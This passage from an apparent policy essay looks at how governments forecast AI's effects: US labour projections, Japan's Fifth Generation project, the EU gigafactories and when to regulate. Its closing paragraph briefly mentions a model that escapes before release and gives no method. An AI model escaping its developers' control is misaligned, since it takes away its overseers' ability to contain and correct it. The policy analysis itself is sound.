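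The commission also found that recent inventions had taken about nine years to attract commercial interest and another five to reach the market, so it concluded that any technology that would matter much in the next decade must already be visible. This rule is sensible for factory machinery but weaker for software that anyone can open in a web browser, since ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release.

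The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which makes the main official projections of American employment, explained in February 2025 how it includes AI in them. Its economists examine one occupation at a time, consider which tasks AI could do, and adjust the expected number of jobs. They assume that new technology will change employment gradually, as it usually has. For 2023 to 2033, the bureau projected that jobs would fall by 4.4 percent for insurance claims adjusters but rise by 1.2 percent for paralegals and 17.9 percent for software developers, compared with a 4 percent rise for all occupations.

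The bureau's projection for developers may still be right even though AI now writes so much code, because cheaper software can also increase demand, as the bureau recognised. The number of jobs depends on which effect is larger. Early evidence is mixed. In August 2025, economists at Stanford University found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Two months later, Yale University's Budget Lab found no unusual change in the overall mix of occupations. Both findings could be correct, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

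Nobody can check the bureau's projections against outcomes yet. If they turn out to be wrong, the most likely reason is timing, because the method assumes that change will continue at its past pace. The experts whose median date for AGI is 2050 would worry less about that assumption than AI lab staff would.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and Europe's gigafactories

Governments also spent public money based on their forecasts. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called Fifth Generation computers, which were meant to translate languages, understand speech, answer questions and give expert advice. One early goal was a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy.

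The engineers chose logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, a program might contain the rule that a parent of someone's parent is that person's grandparent. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, the computer can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. The project built special machines with up to several hundred processors to make many such inferences at once.

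By 1992 the government had spent about $400 million. The machines worked, but companies had little interest in them, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The plan was an excellent forecast of how AI would be used, because people now use AI for everything on that list. Its main errors were about capability and timing. Logic programs needed people to write the rules, and ordinary language has too many exceptions for that. The systems that eventually succeeded, some 25 to 40 years after the project began, learned from huge numbers of examples instead.

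The special hardware also had to compete with ordinary computers that kept getting faster. If their speed doubled every 18 months, they would become about 100 times as fast in ten years (2^(120/18) ≈ 102), so a special machine designed to be 100 times as fast as the ordinary computers of 1982 would have had no advantage by 1992. The project did train many researchers, its cost was small for a national programme, and its defenders can fairly say that research should sometimes fail.

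Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told EU leaders in November 2026 that Europe planned seven AI gigafactories, large computing centres for developing and running AI models, for about €30 billion. A wrong guess about how these centres will be used would do less harm than it did in Japan, because they can run whatever their customers want. But Europe still has to predict correctly how much computing customers will rent there, and when.

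Delay would be expensive because AI chips don't last long. Smith and colleagues assume a working life of five years. If €20 billion of the €30 billion goes on chips, and half of them stand idle for the first two years, the waste is 20 × 0.5 × 2/5 = €4 billion. The plan could also be too small, since €30 billion is a tiny fraction of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in commitments and is unlikely to put Europe level with the American labs. It could still be enough for universities and smaller companies that want computing under European control. The gigafactories can't be judged fairly unless the EU states beforehand which aim it has and what share of the capacity it expects customers to use each year.

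### Do officials have the incentives of incumbents?

Most officials have no old product to protect, so the replacement effect doesn't apply to them directly. The exceptions are agencies that run a service themselves, such as the British Post Office, which stood to earn call charges from its videotex service, Prestel. By Paul Baran's account, the Defense Communications Agency's main problem was that it lacked people who understood digital equipment.

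Governments want their own companies to succeed. In November 2023, when the AI Act was nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and asked for codes of conduct instead. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Such interests affect what a government will support, but they aren't evidence that it has misjudged how people will use AI. Public investment is more prone to wishful thinking, because a ministry that wants money for a large project has to promise large results. Japan's ministry needed a bold goal for this reason, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics never needs one.

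Lack of information explains more of these errors. Berkeley Lab had to revise its estimates when the figures for chip shipments changed, and the AI Office found that the labs' voluntary disclosures were not enough. Officials who depend on companies for facts may also adopt the companies' expectations. The Commission's 2021 proposal is a partial exception. Its drafters had the information, since GPT-3 was public knowledge, but they fitted it into the categories of product safety law, much as AT&T's planners looked for the old part that each new device would replace.

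### Should the rules come after the uses?

The Commission chose in 2021 to regulate mainly harms that had already appeared or were likely to appear soon. There is a good case for this, because a law aimed at the wrong use burdens harmless products and is slow to change once companies have organised themselves around it. If the EU had quickly passed the Council's text of November 2021, general-purpose models would have been exempt just as they became important.

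Waiting to regulate makes sense for moderate harms that a later law can stop, but much less sense for severe or irreversible ones. Suppose an early rule costs companies €50 million a year and has a 25 percent chance of covering the use that turns out to be harmful. If that use does €100 million of damage a year, the rule prevents €25 million a year on average, which is less than it costs. If the damage is €1 billion a year, the rule prevents €250 million a year on average, five times its cost. The break-even point is €200 million of damage a year (50 ÷ 0.25).

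Waiting can also take longer than lawmakers expect. Three years and eight months passed between ChatGPT's release and the start of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. A use that doubles every year grows nearly 13-fold in that time. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they know more, they depend on it.

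Lawmakers are sometimes slow to act even after a harmful use has appeared. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude let people turn photographs of women into fake nude images. Its maker withdrew it within days, but others copied it. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, nearly two years later, would only have required people to disclose that such images were artificial. According to the Commission's *AI Act* page, a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent takes effect in December 2026, seven and a half years after DeepNude. National criminal laws covered some of the harm in the meantime, but they mostly punished people who shared the images, not companies that sold the tools.

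Some rules can be written without forecasting how AI will be used. For example, a duty to report serious incidents applies whatever the model was doing, and it gives officials information they lack. This duty would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and if Scannell's reading of the exemption is correct, it doesn't cover a model that escapes before release.
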